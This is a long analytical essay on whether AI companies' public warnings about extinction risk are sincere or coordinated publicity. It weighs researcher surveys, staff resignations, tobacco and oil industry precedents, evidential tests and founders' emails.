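A person with no AI product who keeps warning about AI is much more likely to be worried than pretending. Such warnings are strong evidence that the labs did not invent the fear to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence about how the labs use that fear now, because people can hold a belief for years and still choose when to mention it.

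Altman's message has varied over time. In late 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. *The Intelligence Age*, his September 2024 essay, did not mention extinction and named only one harm, disruption to jobs. Two years later he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. He may have changed his mind twice as the technology developed. But in 2024 OpenAI was also raising billions of dollars and had less use for frightening talk than a new non-profit did. His statements from 2015 can't settle which explanation is right.

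People can also start AI companies because they believe the warnings, and then find that the belief helps the company. A comment under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the front-runners in the race to build general AI were all "AI Safety companies" and that the safety movement had created the race. When such a company warns about AI, it is also telling recruits and donors why it exists. Its founders could be sincere and still exaggerate the danger when they needed staff.

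The early evidence about Amodei is the most relevant to the charge of coordination. In July 2017 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which labs would neglect safety to get ahead, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. Around the same time, an adviser he had hired suggested a coalition of labs to OpenAI's executives. The record that best supports Amodei's sincerity therefore also shows that, nine years before his essay on pacing, he wanted rival labs to act together. But he was talking about cooperation on safety, and nothing in the interview suggests a joint publicity campaign.

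### What researchers outside the labs think

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

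AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked the question in two other ways. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

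These figures do not mean that half of the researchers expect AI to kill everyone. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive, and most of those who put the risk at about 10% think it probably won't happen. The wording of the question also matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that one version in the 2023 edition asked about the risk from people's inability to control advanced AI, and another set a limit of 100 years. The peer-reviewed account of that edition, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

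Another pair of questions in the 2024 survey gives more reason for caution. Researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. The questions differ, but they are similar enough that the 56-year gap suggests many respondents were guessing.

The low response rate is a weakness. In the worst case, everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is below 10%, and the true share who put it at 10% or more is about one in twenty. But Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly concerns the 2023 edition, that a large bias of this kind is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions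 about extinction. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

Those are good answers to the suspicion that worried people filled the sample, but they don't address the objection that the survey asked a bad question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an earlier edition and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey emphasised "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She says in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

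Many people with nothing to sell evidently share the companies' fear, and that is what matters to the dispute about sincerity, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. The survey doesn't support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned", because it didn't compare them with the labs' leaders. AI Impacts thinks frontier-lab researchers are probably under-represented in the sample, since their employers now publish less at the conferences it drew from.

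Company publicity can't have produced the researchers' original concern, because the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in the 2016 edition, before GPT-2 and before Anthropic existed. Publicity may have raised the number since then. By December 2024 the researchers had all had time to read the extinction statement and its coverage, and the median had doubled within a year.

Most respondents also don't seem to belong to the small group of people who work on AI risk professionally. Only 10.3% of the 2023 sample called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This makes their concern more independent of the labs' friends and donors, but also less well informed.

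Researchers can worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with the companies' warnings. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. The poll is too small to be strong evidence. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced work. Most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society, and 48.5% still expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good.

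Alexander also relies on Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but Hinton had worked for Google for ten years before he resigned in 2023. Still, Hinton gave up the job so that he could speak out, and a retired professor gains little from making Google's products sound powerful. Alexander points out that LeCun, who isn't worried, is the only one of the three who runs an AI company. This is the opposite of what the critics' theory would lead us to expect, but three people are too few to show a pattern.

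### People who left

Employees who resign to give a warning usually give something up. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he couldn't count on that when he refused. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

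The best-known case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing was two months away, so it was a bad time to leave for anyone who cared mainly about money.

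Coxon also wrote that the people building AI, including his former colleagues, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had just accused them of recklessness, so he had no obvious reason to flatter them. If the warnings were an act for the public, someone who had worked inside two of the labs and wanted to embarrass both could have done far more damage by saying so.

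Colleagues who stayed agreed with him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A marketing department would be unlikely to ask Hubinger to tell the public, shortly before a share sale, that his employer had no such plan.

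However, not everyone who leaves a lab over safety becomes poorer. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left the same month and started his own AI company. Their complaints may have been sincere, but they moved to businesses that benefited from OpenAI's reputation for carelessness. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, expected Coxon to have another well-paid AI safety job within a week, but a salary from a non-profit would not replace shares in Anthropic.

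Resignations are also better evidence about the people who leave than about those who stay. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger.

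Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab paid her.

The only interviewee from Anthropic was a former employee. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that labs discourage current staff from discussing the risk, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies wouldn't silence their employees if they wanted to spread fear. That is a reasonable point against a crude publicity campaign, but a company with a carefully planned message would also want to stop its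 employees from improvising, so the silence fits a single-firm strategy. The labs' control is far from complete, since more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter.

Coxon drew far more attention than his predecessors. His post received over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive. He also suggests that the story may have spread through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can produce a sudden wave of similar warnings without an organiser, whether or not the warnings are true.

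### Sincere people with the same friends

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, grants that the people giving the warnings believe them, but says their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He argues that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a community that formed online around trying to think more clearly, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He adds that their jobs, fortunes and romances all depend on this community. He regards the publicity for AI as a by-product of their warnings.

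Karpf is right that agreement within a group of friends is weak evidence of truth, since they may all have heard the claim from the same source, and confidence spreads among them whether or not they are right. But he describes the community too broadly. The survey respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines weren't repeating what Rationalist friends had told them, and Hinton and Bengio were famous scientists long before they took up the cause.

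Karpf doesn't think the executives' beliefs make them honest. He expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever serves their immediate interests, and he expects each to think that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first. On this view, an executive can be sincere about the danger but calculating about when to mention it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes a similar distinction. It accuses Amodei and Altman of building a cartel and concedes that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but calls Anthropic's version of the warning "commercially useful" before a share sale.

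Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that technology companies have come to believe a myth they spent years promoting, that of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. This may explain why journalists question the companies so gently. It is a less convincing explanation for the fear of extinction, which Amodei, Musk and Altman expressed before they had labs to publicise.

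Outsiders can also depend on the same money. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of the frontier labs to become very rich when their companies go public and to spend some of the money on AI policy, where only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to receive it. Those groups' later warnings would be harder to use as evidence because their donors' wealth would come from the companies they are supposed to watch, though their earlier warnings would be no less independent. The academics in the AI Impacts survey are a better check, since most of them are outside that network.

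### Would the plot be stupid?

Zuckerberg's behavior in 2014 gives some support to Alexander's claim that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to think that companies like Facebook could do the world harm with AI. By September 2026 that worry looked justified. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

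The warnings have harmed the companies, which makes a cynical plan less likely, particularly one that they still keep up, but it doesn't rule out an earlier miscalculation. People in business do make bad plans, and a plan that looks foolish in 2026 may have looked sensible in mid-2023. ChatGPT was six months old, data centres were not yet a political issue, and an executive might have hoped for a friendly licensing law without expecting a movement to shut his company down.

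### Do the warnings peak when the labs need money?

Defenders of the labs say the most alarming statements come when the labs are not raising money, the opposite of what one might expect if the warnings were meant to attract investors. Their favourite example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how well AI could turn out, which Amodei published in October 2024 while Anthropic was looking for investors.

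A few dates are enough to show that the record is mixed:

| Public message | Tone | Money raised around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | Alarmed | OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Alarmed | Anthropic had announced $450 million of new investment a week earlier. |
| Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Hopeful | OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new investment nine days later. |
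| Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Hopeful | Amazon added $4 billion to its investment in Anthropic in November. |
| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Alarmed | Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. |

The two hopeful essays show that labs don't always turn to fear when they want money, and the other three messages show that they don't avoid it either. All five came out close to the time of a large investment because the labs have been raising money almost constantly. If a lab is raising money for nine months of every year, three quarters of its warnings will fall in those months by chance. A warning's closeness to a fundraising round is therefore very weak evidence that the lab issued it to attract investors.

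Tone may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that AI could bring enormous advances in medicine within a few years, which makes the technology sound at least as powerful as a warning does. If investors want powerful technology, a hopeful essay can attract them as well as a frightening one. The essay is good evidence that Anthropic didn't need fear to attract investors in 2024, but not that it attracted them without hype.

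A proper study would need every public statement by the labs' leaders over several years. Readers who didn't know the dates would give each statement two scores, one for how dangerous it made AI sound and one for how powerful. The researchers would then compare periods when a lab was seeking money with periods when it wasn't, counting each fundraising period from the first talks with investors because the announcement may come months later. They would also have to allow for events that could frighten anyone, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and include companies like Meta that raise money without such warnings. The most informative comparison would be between what executives said in public and what they told investors in private in the same week.

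## What counts as evidence, and how tobacco and oil campaigns were proved

Courts and historians have compared the public and private statements of cigarette and oil companies. Cigarette makers are the best-documented example of competitors who agreed on a public message. Kayser-Bril had them in mind when he imagined AI executives meeting in secret.

### The cigarette makers' agreement

In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December and says that Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, organised it. The executives agreed to "go along with a public relations program on the health issue", according to the Center for Public Integrity, and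 hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to run it.

Hill & Knowlton noted in a memo of 15 December that the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". The firm's president, John Hill, thought flat denial would look self-interested. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he advised the companies to demand more science and publicise a controversy. On 24 December the firm sent the executives some questions to raise, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes one: "What are the human ills erroneously attributed to tobacco over the centuries?"

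The most revealing record is a planning memo by the same firm, quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The companies agreed that none of them would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others, or claim that a filter or better tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". A company that advertised safer cigarettes might have taken customers from its rivals, so each gave up a possible advantage on the understanding that the others would too. The memo points to an agreement because companies that were only copying one another would have had no such promise to record.

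On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research by independent scientists. *TIRC Announced*, a document from the industry's archives, says that the advertisement listed 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors. Readers could therefore see that the companies were speaking together, but had no way to see the promise about advertising or what the companies knew about smoke.

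The companies also paid for institutions to repeat the message. Their new research committee started with a budget of $1.2 million and 23 Hill & Knowlton employees. Later they gave more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, a trade body whose executive committee consisted of their chief executives. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* draws on the trial court's findings and quotes the executive committee as calling it "of prime importance that the industry maintain a united front". The committee feared that a company acting in its own interest, particularly in its advertising, would expose them all. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a publicist at the institute, told its president that the industry had used "a single strategy" for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him describing it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying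 it".

The United States sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly to fight organised crime. After years of discovery, the trial lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses testifying in person and almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers and had agreed to it explicitly and implicitly. That ruling contained over 4,000 findings of fact, according to a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016). At trial, the companies' lawyers argued that the promises in the Frank Statement were not false when made. On appeal, the companies stopped contesting the facts, and the appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

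The evidence that the companies agreed was strong from the first month, but the evidence that they lied grew over time. When they published the Frank Statement, they had already "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke. Kessler also found, however, that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so an executive in 1954 might have hoped that the early studies were wrong. That hope later became much less believable, yet the companies called the matter an "open question" for more than forty years. Someone at the Tobacco Institute wrote that people could accuse it of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

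Even this enormous record didn't prove everything the government alleged. Kessler rejected the claim that the companies had deliberately held back designs that could have made cigarettes less dangerous. She also found that one company, Liggett, had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and helping the authorities pursue the other companies.

The tobacco companies invoked the *Noerr* rule, which protects businesses that lobby the government together. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this defense because the rule does not cover deliberate falsehoods and the scheme was meant to deceive consumers. AI companies that knowingly lied to their customers could not count on the rule either.

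### The American Petroleum Institute's plan

In April 1998 Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sent colleagues a draft plan they had worked out at a workshop. The United States had recently agreed to the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases, but the Senate had not approved it. The draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), listed 13 contributors, including employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company, and several people from advocacy groups.

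The plan defined "victory" as the point when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science and supporters of the treaty seemed out of touch with reality. It proposed finding and training five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, briefing science writers in the 20 largest media markets, and persuading a television journalist such as John Stossel to make a report. It budgeted $600,000 for the media programme (excluding advertisements), $300,000 for outreach to politicians and schools, and $5 million over at least two years for a new centre that would supply information on climate science. One measure of progress was the share of news articles that questioned the science.

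They had also tested the message in a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% of whom said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change.

Someone leaked the memo to *The New York Times* that same year, according to the Associated Press' *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*. The memo proves that employees of competing companies planned a public message together. But it was a draft, and Walker was still looking for a "plan champion" to take it to possible funders, so the memo alone does not show that anybody paid for the campaign or carried it out as written. Somebody also later disputed the involvement of one listed contributor, Candace Crandall, according to SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)*.

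The memo also doesn't show that the people who wrote it were lying. They claimed that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty. That was a poor description of the field, but they wrote it in a private document and may well have believed it. Walker's memo is therefore good evidence only of an agreement, whereas the cigarette makers left proof of both an agreement and a deception.

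### ExxonMobil's private and public statements

The best-known study of ExxonMobil has the opposite strength, since it is about deception by one company. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents by Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed when they merged in 1999. The documents included internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. The advertorials had all appeared in *The New York Times*.

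One of the two researchers classified every document by whether it accepted or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. To check these judgments, both researchers separately classified 36 documents chosen at random and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. The percentages below leave out documents that took no position.

| Type of document | Number studied | Took a position | Accepted that climate change is real and human-caused |
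|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry group's primer on climate science, which found that contrarians had no convincing arguments against the standard explanation of warming. Two years later Mobil told newspaper readers, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

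The 80% figure for internal documents depends on which doubts are counted. Because scientists were themselves unsure in the early 1980s, Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts about whether warming was happening in documents up to 1990, or doubts about the human role in documents up to 1995. If those doubts are counted, only 3 of 18 internal documents accepted the science without reservation, 11 both accepted and doubted it, and 4 only doubted it. Even so, 14 of the 18 accepted the science at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials.

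The documents also come from different periods. All but two of the internal ones predate the UN climate panel's first report in 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. ExxonMobil could have changed its mind in that time, but the evidence for warming was getting stronger, and the company's own scientists were publishing papers that accepted it in the same years as the advertorials cast doubt on it.

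ExxonMobil objected in the same journal in 2020. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises the argument of Vijay Swarup, a company vice president. He said the study had used Mobil's advertisements from before the merger to contradict Exxon's documents, and had examined a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, which Greenpeace had "cherry-picked". He also cited a review that ExxonMobil had commissioned, which criticised the study's method.

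The first objection is serious, because a difference between two companies doesn't show that either contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) that they had labelled each advertorial with the company that published it. More usefully, they produced a 1983 Mobil report that described how carbon dioxide might warm the planet and warned that public concern could lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". They also said that at most 4% of the advertorials took a position on climate change, so a fair sample was bound to be small. In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* (2020), they analysed more advertisements and found that both Exxon and Mobil had spread doubt.

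Both sides had interests in the dispute. ExxonMobil had paid the reviewer, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, had supported the original study. InsideClimate News had obtained some of the internal documents, and ExxonMobil accuses it of being part of a conspiracy against the company. The additional documents are a good answer to the objection about Mobil. They prove that Exxon and Mobil each misled the public, but not that the two companies had agreed to do so before they merged.

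### The records that settled these cases

Proof of an agreement and proof of insincerity come from different records. Each of the following has a possible counterpart at an AI company.

| Kind of record | Example from tobacco or oil | What to look for at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or notes | Hill & Knowlton's planning memo recorded what the cigarette makers promised. | Notes of a call in which the heads of labs promise to issue warnings |
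| Budget | Cigarette makers jointly paid for the Tobacco Institute. | Payments by several labs for one publicity campaign |
| Shared draft | Walker sent the climate plan to people at several companies for comment. | A warning that rival labs edited together before it came out |
| Assigned role | The climate plan called for five scientists who would be new to the public. | A list of who will speak first and who will then endorse it |
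| Private belief | Cigarette makers accepted internally that smoking causes disease. | Private estimates of the risk that are far lower than the public ones |

Notes recording a promise between companies are the most direct proof of coordination. A budget is also useful evidence, because companies discuss many ideas they never fund. If the labs had put money into a joint campaign, they could not easily dismiss the plan as one employee's suggestion.

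Testimony can fill gaps in the written record. The government's case against the cigarette makers used evidence from many former employees as well as internal documents. A witness who heard two chief executives make a deal would be valuable even if neither of them wrote it down, though a court would have to consider whether the witness had a grudge.

A private statement contradicts a public one only if the same person made both, about the same claim and at roughly the same time. If a lab's product manager thinks extinction is absurd, that does not show that the chief executive was lying when she warned of it. In the cigarette case, many of the false statements came from chief executives and heads of research. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that they did not know what their own companies had found.

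### Denying a danger and announcing one

The cigarette and oil companies played down a danger, while the AI companies announce one. But Kayser-Bril points out that technology firms still play down present harms. In a lawsuit over addictive design in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence of harm was too weak. YouTube belongs to Google, whose head of AI signed the extinction statement, so the same corporation can demand more proof of one harm while warning of another.

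Because of this difference, the same kind of document can be evidence of opposite things. A cigarette maker's private memo linking smoking to cancer was damning because the company denied the link in public, whereas a lab's private memo warning of extinction would be evidence that its public warning was sincere. To prove the warnings insincere, critics would need private statements that contradict them, such as a message in which a chief executive tells investors that the talk of extinction is nonsense.

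An AI warning is also harder to prove false. By 1953, researchers could count people whom smoking had made ill, but nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that may never happen. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% might both call it a "serious danger", so a large gap between a person's public and private numbers would be much better evidence than a difference in tone.

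The cigarette makers' central promise was not to compete on safety, but the labs plainly do. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful lab, and Altman has mocked its warnings. AI companies could still have agreed to give warnings without agreeing on whose models were safest, but an agreement closely modelled on the one made at the Plaza Hotel would not have allowed Anthropic's advertising.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

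Historians and political scientists who trace the cause of a single event often use four kinds of test to weigh evidence, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described in the 1990s. The tests differ in how strongly an explanation predicts the evidence and how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were wrong.

- A **straw in the wind** makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. Two chief executives endorsing the same essay on one day is an example, since they may have arranged it or may simply have read the news.
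- A **hoop test** is one that an explanation must pass to survive, although passing proves little. People can coordinate only if they can communicate, directly or through somebody else. The idea that the Frontier Model Forum arranged the extinction statement fails a hoop test, because the Forum did not exist yet.
- A **smoking gun** strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does not refute it. Hill & Knowlton's planning memo is one. The cigarette makers could have made the same promises aloud and left no memo.
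- A **doubly decisive** test settles the matter either way. A complete and honest record of everything the heads of the labs had said to one another before a joint warning would come close.

Doubly decisive tests are rare because records are seldom complete. Investigators usually must combine several weaker tests, and it helps to decide what each result would mean before looking. Otherwise an eager critic can claim proof of a plot whether or not an email between two labs is found, by treating a missing email as evidence of a cover-up.

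### What each account predicts

The accounts of the AI warnings differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Account | Documents | Timing | Wording | Disagreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Promises, drafts or assigned roles that pass between companies | Statements close together, even without a public event to prompt them | Phrases that appear in shared drafts before anyone publishes them | Complaints when a company drops the warning | Each accepts a cost on condition that the others do |
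| Single-firm strategy | One company's plan, with no part for its rivals | Close to that company's launches, share sales or lobbying | Slogans that suit its own products | Rivals are free to attack the warning | The company expects the benefit to exceed the cost |
| Conscious parallelism | Internal notes about what rivals say and may do next | One company moves and the others follow | Later statements resemble the first | A company breaks away when that pays better | Each will bear a cost only while its rivals seem likely to |
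| Convergent interest | Separate memos about similar benefits | Warnings rise when they would be useful, such as before a vote | Similar themes, with details that suit each company | Quarrels over rules that help one company more than another | Each stops when the warning costs more than it brings in |
| Shared belief | Private worry that matches the public warning | Warnings follow alarming results, and may predate the business | Ideas from the same books and researchers | Arguments about how large the risk is and what to do | Some people keep warning at a loss |

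These predictions are tendencies, and some of them overlap. A sincere agreement, for example, would produce both promises between companies and private worry. Several accounts predict similar wording, so it does little to separate them. Promises between companies, recorded in their files, are more useful evidence because only the coordination account predicts them.

Companies can misjudge what a warning will cost them, so an investigator should ask what executives expected when they gave it. A forecast from the finance department would help more than the following year's revenue figures.

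### How far evidence should move a reader

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if an explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. The calculation works in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that several labs agreed on a warning, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then the labs' chief executives endorse the warning on the same day. The reader thinks this would happen 80% of the time if the labs had agreed and 40% of the time otherwise, since executives often react quickly to the same news. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which doubles the odds to 2 to 9 and raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to about 18%.

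The endorsements would be fairly common even without an agreement, so despite the 80% figure, they should make the reader only a little more confident that the labs agreed.

Now suppose a lawsuit forces the labs to hand over their internal files, which contain a joint messaging plan. The reader thinks a search would find such a plan only 30% of the time if there had been an agreement, because people can agree by phone, delete messages or use an adviser whose files nobody searches. Without an agreement, the chance of finding something that looks like a joint plan is 0.1%, perhaps because an employee wrote an ambitious proposal that nobody accepted. The likelihood ratio is 300, so the odds of an agreement rise from 2:9 to 600:9, or a chance of about 98%.

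If the search finds no plan, that is only weak evidence against an agreement. The chance of finding nothing is 70% if there is an agreement and 99.9% if there isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. This lowers the chance of an agreement from 18% to about 13%.

A search that finds no plan is stronger evidence against an agreement if the search was thorough. If investigators had read enough to have a 90% chance of finding any plan that existed, finding nothing would reduce the chance of an agreement from 18% to about 2%. If they had read only a few press releases and had a 5% chance of finding one, finding nothing would reduce it only to 17%.

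The result also depends on what kind of document the search finds. If it is an unfunded draft like Walker's, the reader might think that a search would turn up something similar 1% of the time even without an agreement. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 300 to 30, and the chance of an agreement would be about 87%. The draft would be much stronger evidence if somebody at another lab had replied to it, paid for it or followed it.

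People who start with different opinions can use the same method. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 2% after the endorsements, while someone who began at 50% would reach 67%. They would still disagree about as much as before. If both then saw the joint plan and gave it a ratio of 300, they would reach about 86% and 99.8%.

Several pieces of weak evidence can together be strong if they are independent. Five pieces that each have a ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 32, which would raise a 10% chance to about 78%. But if five executives comment on the same break-in, multiplying the ratios would count one cause five times.

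Readers in 1954 had only the Frank Statement and no way to search the cigarette makers' files, so they could learn almost nothing from their failure to find Hill & Knowlton's memo. Forty years later, journalists were quoting the firm's memos, and the government eventually had years to question the companies and examine their papers. Even that search had gaps, because the companies had destroyed some documents.

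## What AI companies' internal and legal documents show

Most of the AI companies' internal documents that are now public come from a dispute among OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. That March, OpenAI published the first emails to show that Musk had supported its plans to raise money (Fortune, 2024). Musk's lawyers later filed many more with the court, and *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* collects exhibits released during the 2026 trial.

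Each side chose documents that hurt the other in a dispute about money and control, so neither had much reason to look for evidence of a publicity campaign about extinction. The emails are still valuable evidence because the founders wrote the best-known ones between 2015 and 2018, years before critics accused AI companies of using extinction warnings as advertising, so they can't have been trying to answer that charge.

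### What the founders feared in private

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't possible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprints the message from public records in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

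The email fits the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Altman had published on his blog three months earlier, since someone who thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to wonder how to stop it. It also contains an early version of the argument that labs still use to justify themselves, that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the right people should do it.

But Altman's private email may not have been candid, because he was writing to Musk, a rich man who had already compared AI to summoning a demon and whose help he wanted. In his August 2024 complaint, Musk alleged that Altman had deceived him by preying on his concern about AI's existential dangers. If this is true, Altman used the fear of extinction to raise money, though from one donor rather than the public. The February blog post counts somewhat against the allegation, because Altman had already said the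 same thing publicly. But he could have believed in the danger and still known which argument would move Musk.

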